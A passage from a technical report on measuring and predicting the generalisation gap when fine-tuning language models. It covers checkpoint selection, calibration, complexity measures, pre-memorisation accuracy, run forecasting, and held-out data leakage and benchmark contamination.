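Some evidence also favours validation loss. O'Neill and colleagues used a language model to judge how well 224 fine-tuned versions of two 8-billion-parameter models did business tasks. Among runs with the same base model, dataset and type of fine-tuning, which differed only in learning rate and batch size, those with lower loss tended to be judged better. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that loss and judged quality ranked the runs identically.

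These runs all lasted one epoch, which may explain the difference. After one epoch, a high validation loss mostly means the model has learned too little or training was unstable. After several epochs, it can also mean the model has become overconfident. Loss was a poor predictor of the judge's marks across model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks, but the judge gave the Llama models lower marks.

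The choice of criterion also depends on whether the developer uses it to stop training or only to pick a checkpoint afterwards. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, tested this on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. For each run, they compared the chosen checkpoint's test score with the best test score of any checkpoint in the run. When they trained to the end and chose afterwards, choosing by the target measure usually worked best. On the tabular data, with F1 as the target and cross-entropy as the training loss, 95% of the checkpoints chosen by validation F1 fell short of the best by less than 17.1%. For checkpoints chosen by validation loss, the figure was 31.2%.

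When Apicella and colleagues stopped training after 20 epochs without improvement, the order reversed, and the shortfall was 43.4% with validation F1 and 33.5% with validation loss. This is probably because F1, like accuracy, changes only when an answer flips, so it can stay flat for many epochs while the model is still improving, whereas loss reflects small changes. They tested no language models, and their small networks trained for up to 20,000 epochs, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over to fine-tuning. But it is probably still better to finish the planned training if the budget allows, save checkpoints along the way, and compare them afterwards on the task itself.

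### A wide gap and a better model

In reinforcement learning, the gap and quality can grow together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with RLVR on a single problem. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, also gave 73.6%.

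When the model trained on one problem, its training accuracy (the share of its attempts at that problem that were correct) came close to 100% within the first 100 steps, so the gap to MATH500 was about 26 points by the end. The run on 1,209 problems had not reached its maximum training accuracy after 2,000 steps, so its gap was narrower, but its accuracy on MATH500 was the same.

When a model was trained on a single problem, its test accuracy kept rising after it had reached a perfect score on that problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalisation. For one training problem, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. For another, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, about half of the full rise from 17.6% to 35.7%.

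In the later phase, a narrowing gap did mean a better model, but only because training accuracy was fixed near 100%. This did not hold over the whole run. One of the training problems is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model gave the expected answer, 12.8, in only 6.3% of 128 attempts. If the grader accepted only that answer, the gap to MATH500 started at about −30 points. It must then have widened greatly before it began to narrow, while the model kept improving.

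A single problem can teach so much under RLVR because the model writes 1,024 new attempts at it at each step, and training reinforces the ones that reach the right answer. After 1,400 steps the model has written well over a million attempts, many of them different from one another. Cross-entropy training on one worked solution would show the model the same text every time.

The model did eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps of training on the wind problem, its solutions to that problem became a mixture of correct working and unintelligible text in several languages. Its solutions to test problems stayed readable, and its test accuracy remained high.

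This case is limited evidence because MATH500 problems are not drawn from the same source as one problem about a sail, so the gap mixes ordinary overfitting with a difference between kinds of problem. Some of the improvement is also unlikely to be new mathematical ability. Wang and colleagues found that learning to present answers in the right format may account for much of the gain from some training problems and a large part of the gain from the full training set. When they removed the reward and only encouraged the model to vary its choice of words, MATH500 accuracy still rose by 27.4 points. A model that can improve this much without any reward must already have had most of the skills. Rahman and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since a handful of prompts was enough for Qwen models but not for Llama.

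Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) describe a milder mismatch between training and test results in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on number puzzles using GRPO, a common form of RLVR that reinforces attempts that do better than the model's average. They then repeated the training, but every ten steps they reduced each weight matrix's change from the base model to its strongest direction and continued from there.

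Standard training earned clearly higher rewards on the training puzzles, but the two methods scored almost the same on the test puzzles. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting, because part of what the model learned raised its training reward without helping on new puzzles. The standard models had a wider gap, but their test accuracy was no worse, so they had not overfitted in the strict sense. The comparison also uses rewards logged during training. The altered method kept discarding part of the model's progress, which would lower those rewards regardless of what the model had learned about the puzzles.

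Models trained with the altered method had a narrower gap but did markedly worse on a test of safety knowledge. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues took finished models and kept only the strongest direction of change. One 7-billion-parameter model then fell from 77.4% to 73.2% on the safety test and from 78.2% to 74.6% on following instructions, and most of the other models also did worse. Ye and colleagues conclude that their method reduces the mismatch they set out to explain but is not a way to improve RLVR.

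### What a small gap can limit: overconfidence

The best argument for a small gap concerns the model's confidence rather than its accuracy. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 95% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time has a calibration error of 15 percentage points.

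Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, argue that a small gap keeps this error small. Their argument has three steps:

1. The calibration error on test data can't exceed the error on training data plus the difference between the two. This is simple arithmetic.
2. Neural networks trained with cross-entropy have almost no calibration error on their own training examples, even when they still get many of them wrong.
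3. The difference in calibration error between training and test data is no larger than the difference in ordinary error, which is the accuracy gap.

The calibration error on test data is therefore at most about as large as the accuracy gap. In the table above, it should be at most about 9 points for run C (92% training accuracy, 83% test accuracy) and about 1 point for run A (55% and 54%).

Steps 2 and 3 have been observed but not proved. Carrell and colleagues checked them on six kinds of image classifier trained from scratch, and say that neither holds universally. The limit is often reached late in training because a network that has fitted every training example becomes almost certain of all its answers, including its wrong answers to new questions. Its calibration error on test data then approaches its test error, which equals the gap because the network no longer makes training errors.

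A model can have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. In the first thousand batches of one run, the calibration error was below 5 points while the network still misclassified more than 20% of test images. The coin-tossing model is perfectly calibrated if it reports 50% confidence. So the argument supports reading a small gap as a sign that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, whether that accuracy is high or low.

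Later work on language models suggests that the argument applies to fewer cases than it first seems, because step 2 depends on cross-entropy training. Nakkiran, one of the 2022 team, returned to the question with Bradley and other colleagues in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They ran over 650 tests in which a model answered each question 50 times, then grouped the answers by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Models that had gone through later stages of training were often overconfident.

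They traced part of the difference to the type of training by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on human-style preferences between pairs of answers. They attribute this to cross-entropy loss, which penalises misplaced confidence. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would lower its loss. A reward for correct answers creates no such pressure. A small gap after RLVR is therefore weak evidence of good calibration, because there is no reason to expect the model to be calibrated even on its training problems.

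The argument is also weaker when models write out their reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through school mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up a modest share of the 50 attempts at a problem. A model can't compute the probability that it will reach an answer before it has done the working.

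Step 3 compares examples from the same source, whereas developers often fine-tune a model on general instructions and then use it for something else. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning raised the accuracy of six models by 3.7% on average and their calibration error by 13.1%. Formatting the questions as a chat added a further 2.7%. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also found that instruction tuning made models overconfident on MMLU. It suggests treating this as a result of distribution shift, since the instructions differ from the test questions. In its experiments, label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the reference one, lowered calibration error in all the models tested, with almost no effect on accuracy.

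Overconfidence can also grow on questions of the same kind. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trained Llama3-8B on science questions and sorted the questions by whether the model already knew the answer. On questions it already knew, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept climbing, passing 85% on average for right and wrong answers alike. On questions it did not know, accuracy and confidence rose together. Moderating the training on material the model already knew cut its calibration error by 57% on average without reducing accuracy.

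The held-out answers used to compute the gap can also be used to compute the calibration error, provided the model's confidence was recorded with them. Calibration error is a more direct check than the gap, and it can decide between models with similar accuracy. Ruan and colleagues compared two LLaMA checkpoints that were almost level on school mathematics, but the later one was clearly more overconfident. If users will rely on the model's confidence, the earlier checkpoint is the better choice.

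## Can the gap be predicted without held-out data?

Measuring the gap takes labelled examples that the model has not trained on, and these can be hard to spare. If a hospital has 500 labelled case notes and holds back 100, it trains on a fifth fewer. Even then, if the model gets 80 of the 100 right, its held-out accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A signal from the training data alone would let the hospital train on all 500 notes. It could also guide a run in progress by showing which examples the model has merely memorised.

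This report has already discussed two such signals, the gradient dispersion measured by Li and colleagues and the bounds for heavily compressed updates. Researchers have tried many others, at first on image networks.

### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

A complexity measure is a quantity that should be lower when the gap is narrower, and that a developer can compute without a validation set. Most of them belong to four families:

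- Norms measure the size of the weights, or how far training has moved them from their starting values.
- Margins measure how far the correct label's score lies above the runner-up's on the training examples.
- Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises after a small change to the weights.
- Gradient noise measures how much the gradient varies from one batch to the next.

The reasoning is similar for all four. A model that needs large or very precisely set weights to fit its examples, or that fits them only narrowly, has probably fitted some of their accidental features too.

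Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested how well over 40 measures predict the generalisation gap, using more than 10,000 image networks. They varied seven settings, including batch size, depth and learning rate, and trained each network to the same training loss. They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how often, in a pair of networks, the one with the higher value of the measure also has the wider gap. The score is 1 if this is true of every pair, −1 if it is true of none, and 0 if it is true of half.

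A measure can score well on this test just by tracking one setting that affects the gap, such as network depth. Jiang and colleagues considered a hypothetical measure that records only depth and is otherwise random, which would score 0.362. They therefore added a stricter score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over all seven settings. The depth measure scores 0.11 on this stricter version.

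Sharpness measures predicted the gap best overall, and gradient noise and training speed were also somewhat predictive. Many norm-based measures did badly. One of these, taken from a well-known theoretical bound, multiplies together the spectral norms of the layers (the most that each layer can stretch its input). It had a very strong negative correlation with the gap, so networks with higher values tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the measure was meant to predict.

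Even measures from the better families were imprecise. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), two measures that combine sharpness with the size of the weights got 0.360 and 0.398 on the stricter score. A score of 0.398 means the measure puts about 70% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

Sharpness also transfers poorly to language models. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the usual version of sharpness did not reliably predict the gap for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With AdamW, a common update rule in fine-tuning, sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the loss gap, the opposite of what the theory implies.

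### Why ranking the gap does not rank the models

Suppose someone found a perfect measure, one that always identified which of two models had the wider gap. It still would not show which model was better, because test error also depends on training error. In these invented figures, it would favour model Q:

| Model | Training error | Gap (points) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 14 | 16% |
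| Q | 10% | 9 | 19% |

Even with the training errors, the ranking of the gaps may not show which model is better. If P's gap were 20 points instead of 14, the ranking and both training errors would be unchanged, but P would have a test error of 22% and Q would be the better model. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* and add that it matters more for language than for images. The gap ranks models correctly if they all fit their training set completely, as image networks often do, but language models trained on large datasets usually don't. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by training every network to the same loss.

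Yang and colleagues then tested 28 measures on several hundred Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained 360 of them to translate, varying the amount of data, model size and training settings. Measures based on margins and on one kind of sharpness predicted the gap well. None predicted test error satisfactorily, and some often ranked the models in reverse order.

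The better-performing measures describe how the eigenvalues of the weight matrices are spread, and they need no data. Yang and colleagues don't expect any such measure to work for every kind of model, because these measures don't account for the task. They are most hopeful about comparisons within one class, such as between successive checkpoints of one run.

Two studies from 2026 used such a signal to choose a model, though neither involved language models. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained small networks to predict properties of molecules, the fitness of protein variants and the response of cells to drugs. In each repetition they trained the same 48 configurations and picked one, either by validation loss or by a new signal based on how strongly the network's internal units respond to training examples. In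 most of the tasks, the test data differed in kind from the training data.

The signal correlated with the gap on most tasks. For choosing a model, it worked about as well as validation loss on the molecular tasks, where validation loss was already a fair guide. A better guide was most needed on one protein task, where the validation ranking had almost no relation to the final ranking. The model chosen using the signal did slightly worse there (a rank correlation of 0.303 with the true fitness values) than one chosen by validation loss (0.320) or at random (0.312).

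On another protein task, selecting networks by the signal gave a lower squared error than selecting them by validation loss in all 20 repetitions. But in the typical network selected by the signal, 99.8% of the internal units were dead and the output was almost constant. Its error was the same as that of always predicting the training average, and it could not rank one variant above another. It scored well because its internal responses were weak, so, like the coin-tossing model with a gap of zero, it had a good score but made useless predictions.

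The other study, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a measure that works on one kind of test data works on another. It trained three types of image network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean pictures and on versions with added blur, noise and similar damage. Measures that ranked the networks well on clean pictures did not reliably do so on damaged ones, and some that looked useless on clean pictures were informative on damaged ones. Results also varied by network type. Measures of miscalibration had an average rank correlation of 0.355 with the gap on damaged pictures for one type, and 0.044 and 0.092 for the other two.

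Average correlations also hid failures in specific comparisons. When two sets of runs differed only in learning rate, many measures ranked their gaps no better than chance, and some did worse, so these measures would be of little help in tuning the learning rate.

Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to pick a run, then scored that run's gap on damaged pictures from 0 (the smallest gap of any run) to 1 (the largest). Runs picked by the best measure, a form of sharpness, scored 0.132 on average, compared with 0.178 for runs picked by accuracy on clean validation pictures and 0.394 for runs picked at random. The 95% intervals for the sharpness measure and validation accuracy overlap widely, so the sharpness measure has no clear advantage.

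This test aimed for a narrow gap, but Nakai and colleagues warn that the run with the narrowest gap may not be the most accurate. In their main comparison it should be close to the most accurate, because they kept only runs with a training loss of at most 0.01. A misclassified picture adds at least 0.69 to the loss before averaging, so these runs can misclassify at most about 1.4% of the training pictures. Without that filter, a selector could again favour a network that had learned little.

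### Estimating held-out accuracy directly

A signal that directly estimates test performance avoids the problem of the two terms. One way to estimate it is to use unlabelled examples, which are often plentiful when labelled ones are scarce. In *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, Johnson and Zhang (2023) trained several image networks with the same recipe on the same data, changing only random elements such as the order of the examples. They then compared the networks' predicted probabilities on unlabelled pictures. If networks trained the same way often disagree on new examples, many of their answers depend on chance.

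This difference, called inconsistency, tracked the gap more reliably than sharpness did. It did so across training recipes only if training ended steadily, with a learning rate that fell towards zero or with the weights averaged over many updates. With a constant high learning rate, the last few updates made the networks differ in ways that did not reflect the gap.

Counting how often two such networks choose different labels is simpler. Earlier researchers had found that this disagreement rate is about equal to the test error when the networks fit their training set perfectly. If two classifiers disagree on 18 of 100 unlabelled texts, each should be right on about 82% of new ones. Johnson and Zhang found that disagreement and test error were nearly equal in some settings but had a more complicated relation in others. The estimate will be too optimistic if the models make the same mistakes,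 which fine-tuned copies of one base model are especially likely to do. The rule Chang and colleagues tested, keeping the checkpoint that agrees most with the majority, uses a similar idea within a single run.

Kang and colleagues use the training questions instead. In their experiments with written mathematics, models came to answer these questions correctly in one of two ways. On some questions, they learned to solve the problem in their own words before they could reproduce the reference solution. On others, they gave wrong answers until they could recite the reference solution. Training accuracy ends up perfect on both kinds of question, but only the first kind suggests a skill that will carry over to new questions.

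Their measure, pre-memorisation accuracy, separates the two. For each training question:

1. At each checkpoint, sample several solutions and record the accuracy, meaning the share that end in the right answer.
2. Compute the perplexity of the reference solution, which is 1 if the model is certain to write exactly that text and higher otherwise.
3. If the perplexity is at or below a threshold *p*, treat the question as memorised and replace its accuracy at that checkpoint with zero.
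4. Take the highest of these figures so far.
5. If the model's current accuracy on the question is lower still, use the current accuracy.

For checkpoint *m* this gives

PreMemAcc(*m*) = min{ max over *m*′ ≤ *m* of Acc(*m*′)·1[Perp(*m*′) > *p*], Acc(*m*) },

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The sentence in the paper that defines "memorised" has the inequality the wrong way round. It counts an example as memorised when its perplexity is above the threshold, but the formula works only if memorised examples are those below it.

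Take the question about the girl who sells clips. The figures here are invented, with a threshold of 1.2:

| Epoch | Perplexity of reference solution | Accuracy | Accuracy after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 95% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.03 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.01 | 100% | 0% |

The highest figure in the last column is 80% and the current accuracy is 100%, so the pre-memorisation accuracy is 80%. If accuracy on another question peaked at 10% before the model could recite the solution, that question's pre-memorisation accuracy is 10%. Training accuracy is 100% for both questions, but their pre-memorisation accuracy averages 45%.

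Kang and colleagues averaged the measure over each training set and compared it with test accuracy in 52 fine-tuning runs. The peak learning rates ranged from 0.0000005 to 0.0005, the runs lasted from one to twelve epochs, and the training sets were full, half or quarter size. The measure accounted for most of the variance in test accuracy (R²):

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.95 |
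| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The points also lay close to the line y = x, so the measure estimated the models' test accuracy as well as their ranking. Plain training accuracy did not predict test accuracy, since several models with nearly perfect training accuracy had very different test accuracies.

Kang and colleagues also compared their measure with three older ones on Llama and GSM8K: the variance of the gradient, the distance of the weights from their starting point, and a method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. Their measure had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap, while the other three had correlations between −0.72 and 0.59, one of them close to zero. The comparison is unfair to the confidence method, which was designed for unlabelled examples from the data on which accuracy is to be predicted. Kang and colleagues applied it to training data, where a model that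 has memorised its examples is confident about nearly all of them.

### How far accuracy before memorisation replaces a test set

The measure still depends on labelled test data, which is needed to choose the threshold. Kang and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that best predicted test accuracy. The right value depends on the base model and the task, so a developer has to repeat the search for each new combination.

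One fitted number is unlikely to explain such high R² values by itself, and two checks support this. A threshold tuned on one to three runs also worked on other runs, and a threshold tuned on half of the test questions worked on the other half. However, the runs used for tuning must differ in test accuracy and include some memorisation. A developer who already has a labelled test set and several finished runs could measure their accuracy directly.

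A high R² is also weaker evidence that a predictor can distinguish similar runs than that it can distinguish very different ones. The learning rates varied a thousandfold, so some runs had probably learned very little and others a lot. If test accuracies across such runs had a standard deviation of 15 points, an R² of 0.94 would leave a typical error of almost 4 points. A predictor with that error could identify a bad learning rate, but it would not reliably separate two good recipes.

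The measure applies only when a question has one right answer and many valid solutions. In a classification task the reference is a single label, so giving the right answer is the same as reproducing the reference. In RLVR there is usually no reference solution to compare with. The published version of the study (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) limits the claim to mathematics in its title, *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* The measure also takes a lot of compute, because it needs several sampled solutions to every training question at every checkpoint. With 5,000 questions, ten samples and six checkpoints, it needs 300,000 solutions.

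Pre-memorisation accuracy may be most useful for the information it gives about individual training questions, which a test set can't provide. Kang and colleagues made two models begin their answers to training questions with a harmless phrase such as "First" or "We know that". Accuracy, which had been almost perfect, dropped much more on questions with low pre-memorisation accuracy than on the others. The models could recite the solutions to the questions with the larger drop but could not reach the answers another way.

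They then used the measure to decide what data to add. In each of five rounds, they took the questions with pre-memorisation accuracy below 0.75, had a GPT model rephrase them, and retrained with the new versions added. On GSM8K, this reached the same test accuracy as adding data at random, with half as many examples. On the easier levels of MATH, random selection needed 1.5 times as many examples. The method also beat selecting problems by length or rated difficulty. A rough threshold is enough for this use, because the aim is to find weak spots rather than forecast a score.

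### Forecasting a run before it finishes

Developers also want to know how a fine-tuned model will score before they pay for the training. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with LoRA, varying the dataset and settings, and recorded each model's final accuracy on MMLU. They then trained a predictor of that accuracy on 24 features. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, its share of near-duplicates and the perplexity of its answers under the base model. The other ten come from a trial of 100 training steps and include how steadily the loss falls.

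On 370 runs that the predictor had not seen, the typical error was 1.47 percentage points. The table compares this with simpler methods:

| Method | Typical error (points) | Forecasts within 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation from the trial | 7.43 | 23.9% |
| Dataset features only | 3.50 | 32.8% |
| Trial features only | 3.38 | 35.8% |
| Scores of smaller stand-in models | 2.11 | 67.9% |
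| All 24 features | 1.47 | 82.5% |

The flatness of the loss around the weights, the opposite of sharpness, was one of the two most influential features. Flatness is unreliable on its own, but it was useful when combined with other features in a predictor fitted to one base model.

In one case the predictor forecast a score of 21.2%, and the finished model got 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The most damaging features were an unstable loss and a large share of near-duplicates. Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, changed the optimiser settings and removed duplicates and outliers, and the score rose to 48.7%. They made all the changes together, so it's unclear which ones raised the score.

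The error is small partly because the runs differed so much. The figures for straight-line extrapolation imply that final scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so many runs were plainly bad. The predictor weeded these out well. With a cut-off of 55% on the predicted score, 36% of runs went on to full training, which saved 58% of the compute and kept 94.5% of the runs that would have passed. Finding the very best runs was harder. Only 2.9% of all runs scored above 70%, and with the cut-off at that level, just over a quarter of the runs the predictor let through actually scored above 70%.

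The forecasts still need labelled data. The predictor learned from the test scores of earlier runs, and it needs new ones for each base model. Its typical error was 5.02 points when fitted to 400 runs of Llama-3-8B and 3.75 points when fitted to 450 runs of a much smaller Qwen model. It also predicted scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, rather than on a held-out part of each fine-tuning set. These forecasts estimate how much fine-tuning on a dataset will help or damage general knowledge, which can differ from how well the model learns the task in the dataset.

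Longer trials give diminishing returns. Going from no trial to 100 steps cut the typical error from 3.50 to 1.47 points, but another 100 steps raised the share of forecasts within 2 points by only 0.3 points. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026) offer an explanation in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*. They split the expected squared error into a part that would remain even if the forecaster watched the whole run and a part that shrinks as the trial gets longer. Once training reaches a smooth phase, they argue, the second part can't shrink faster than *K*/*c*^α, where *c* is the length of the trial and *K* and α depend on the task. If α is 1, halving that part takes at least twice as many steps.

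General-purpose language models can also forecast training curves without being trained on past runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*) collected 682 real training runs, including 150 from controlled fine-tuning experiments. They gave 11 language models the first 20% of each run's curve, along with the run's settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65, while the best curve-fitting program, which had no information about the experiment, scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13.

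No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. This seems to conflict with TuneAhead's screening results, but that predictor was trained on hundreds of runs of a single base model and had detailed measurements of each dataset. The runs that Zhao and colleagues collected came from many projects, and some had only sparse logs. Adding related runs to the prompt cut the error on loss curves by 39%, which also suggests that data from similar runs is the main factor.

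Zhao and colleagues forecast a quantity from the training log, usually the training loss or the reward. Unlike complexity measures, which try to predict only the gap, these forecasts predict only the training score. When every run ends with almost perfect training accuracy, as in the ten-epoch runs by Li and colleagues, even a perfect forecast of that accuracy does not help predict how the models will do on new examples.

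## Is the held-out data really unseen?

A held-out score estimates accuracy on new examples only if the held-out examples are new to the model, and often they are not. Copies of training examples end up in the held-out set, developers use one validation set to choose among many runs, and test questions appear in the base model's pretraining data. Each raises held-out accuracy without changing training accuracy, so the measured gap is smaller than the true one.

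### Copies on both sides of the split

Suppose a fine-tuned model gets 95% of its training examples right and 70% of examples that are really new. If 20% of the held-out items are copies of training examples, and the model answers all the copies correctly, its held-out score is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%.

The gap shrinks from 25 points to 19 with no change in the model. More generally, if a share *s* of the held-out items are copies, and the model's accuracy is *m* on copies and *a* on new items, the copies add *s*(*m* − *a*) to the score. Weak models therefore gain most. When 20% of the items are copies and the model gets all of them right, a model that gets 50% of new items right gains 10 points, and one that gets 90% right gains 2.

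Copies can also reverse a ranking. Suppose another model fits its training examples less closely and gets 80% of the copies and 74% of the new examples right. It scores 75.2% and ranks below the first model, although it is 4 points better on new examples. Copies can hide overfitting too, because a model that memorises more of its training set gets more of the copies right.

A random split of business data can contain far more copies than this. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) used 1.26 million purchase records from two US state governments, each with a code for the type of goods. Organisations keep buying the same things, so after a random split about 61% of the test rows had item descriptions that also appeared in the training set. On the Californian records, the best simple classifier got 56.0% of the repeated descriptions right and 31.9% of the new ones. Repeats made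 up 58% of its test rows, so its overall accuracy was about 46%, 14 points above its accuracy on new descriptions. The classifier got so many repeats wrong partly because buyers had often given the same description different codes.

On one of the two sets of records, the random split also showed no clear difference between a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, and a method that finds the most similar training description and copies its code. Under three other ways of splitting the data, DistilBERT was 2.3 to 3.6 points ahead.

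A score that includes repeated items is a fair forecast of accuracy in use if an organisation will keep buying the same batteries, so Gupta also tested on later periods without removing the repeats. However, such a score does not measure accuracy on new items.

Exact matching misses many copies. bAbI is a set of short stories with questions that test simple reasoning. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that in one bAbI task, 80.2% of the test items had the same question and relevant sentences as a training item. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a stricter check on a collection of old Polish texts. For each held-out document, the developers computed the share of its five-word sequences that occurred anywhere in the training text. They had already removed duplicates, but 51 of 2,944 held-out documents still had a share of at least 90%. Some were the same newspaper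 issue under two library numbers, and others were the same book scanned by two libraries. The developers moved every document with a share of at least 50% to the training side and repeated the check until it found none.

A simpler approach is to group near-duplicates before splitting and keep each group on one side of the split. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) tried this on shop product photographs. A random split left 60.5% of the test images with an identical copy in the training set, and a fine-tuned network got 43.8% of those right, compared with 28.7% of the rest. After grouping, at most 0.9% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set.

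### Choosing the best of many runs

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model 20 times with different settings, and all 20 versions have a population accuracy of 80%. On a validation set of 500 examples, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 83.3%, which is 1.87 standard errors too high. If the version with that score has a training accuracy of 95%, its generalisation gap will appear to be 11.7 points when it is actually 15.

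Runs from one base model make many of the same mistakes, so the bias is smaller than it would be if their scores were independent. If the correlation between the runs' scores is 0.75, the bias halves to about 1.7 points. It grows with more runs or fewer validation examples.

The bias can be very large in extreme cases. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, cite an experiment with random labels, where every classifier has a true error of 50%. The best of 100,000 candidates had an average error of 16.8% in cross-validation, which tests a model on each part of the data after training it on the rest. In another of their examples, researchers tuned a classifier on 64 validation examples, and its error was about 4% on those examples but about 20% on test data. The datasets were small and the classifiers simple, and Cory-Wright and Gómez note that the bias does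 not always appear.

An untouched test set removes this bias, because a run's chance advantage on the validation questions does not carry over to different ones. The final report should use the test score to compute the gap. If the developer sees the result, changes the recipe and tests again, the test set becomes a second validation set.

Nested cross-validation can replace a separate test set when data are too scarce for one. An outer loop holds back part of the data, runs the whole selection procedure on the rest, and scores the selected model on the part held back. On 13 real datasets, Cory-Wright and Gómez found that the selected decision tree's ordinary cross-validation error was on average 10.3% below its test error. With an outer loop and a penalty on unstable models, the estimate was 0.2% above the test error. For a language model, nested cross-validation means repeating every fine-tuning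 run several times.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

Fine-tuning studies often use public benchmarks as held-out data, but web pages that reproduce a benchmark can end up in a base model's pretraining data. Held-out accuracy is then too high even before fine-tuning starts. Removing copies from the fine-tuning set doesn't correct this, and developers seldom publish the pretraining data, so researchers usually can't check it for copies.

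*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct test. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation, but let them keep writing after they had answered. Some models went on to write out further questions from the same test set, in order and with the correct answers, although the prompt contained none of them. Two even reproduced a misspelling from the original. The table shows the share of each test set that a model wrote out exactly, including the answer:

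| Test set | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A zero does not prove that the pretraining data were clean, only that this test found nothing.

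The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recomputed the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. This correction is too harsh, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, for example, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. Only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, so ERNIE must have got about 86% of those right. That is a better estimate of its ability than 17%, but it may still be too high, because ERNIE may have seen some of those questions without being able to recite them.

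If a developer fine-tuned this model on the GSM8K training set and tested it on the GSM8K test set, held-out accuracy would be about 91% before fine-tuning began. The gap could exceed about 9 points only if fine-tuning lowered test accuracy, so a small gap would be weak evidence of generalisation.

*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French models, tested contamination by deliberately adding complete benchmark test sets to the training data late in training. This had a substantial effect on the final scores. The developers thought such intensive leakage unlikely in practice, but the ERNIE results suggest that it does happen.

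Contamination may also explain part of the gains from reinforcement learning on very few prompts. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that several methods with little or no useful feedback, including one with random rewards, raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models but failed on Llama and OLMo. The paper attributes unreliable results of this kind to data contamination. This pattern also fits the pretraining explanation that Rahman and colleagues favour, so the failure on other models can't by itself distinguish that explanation from contamination.

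### Training examples the base model already knows

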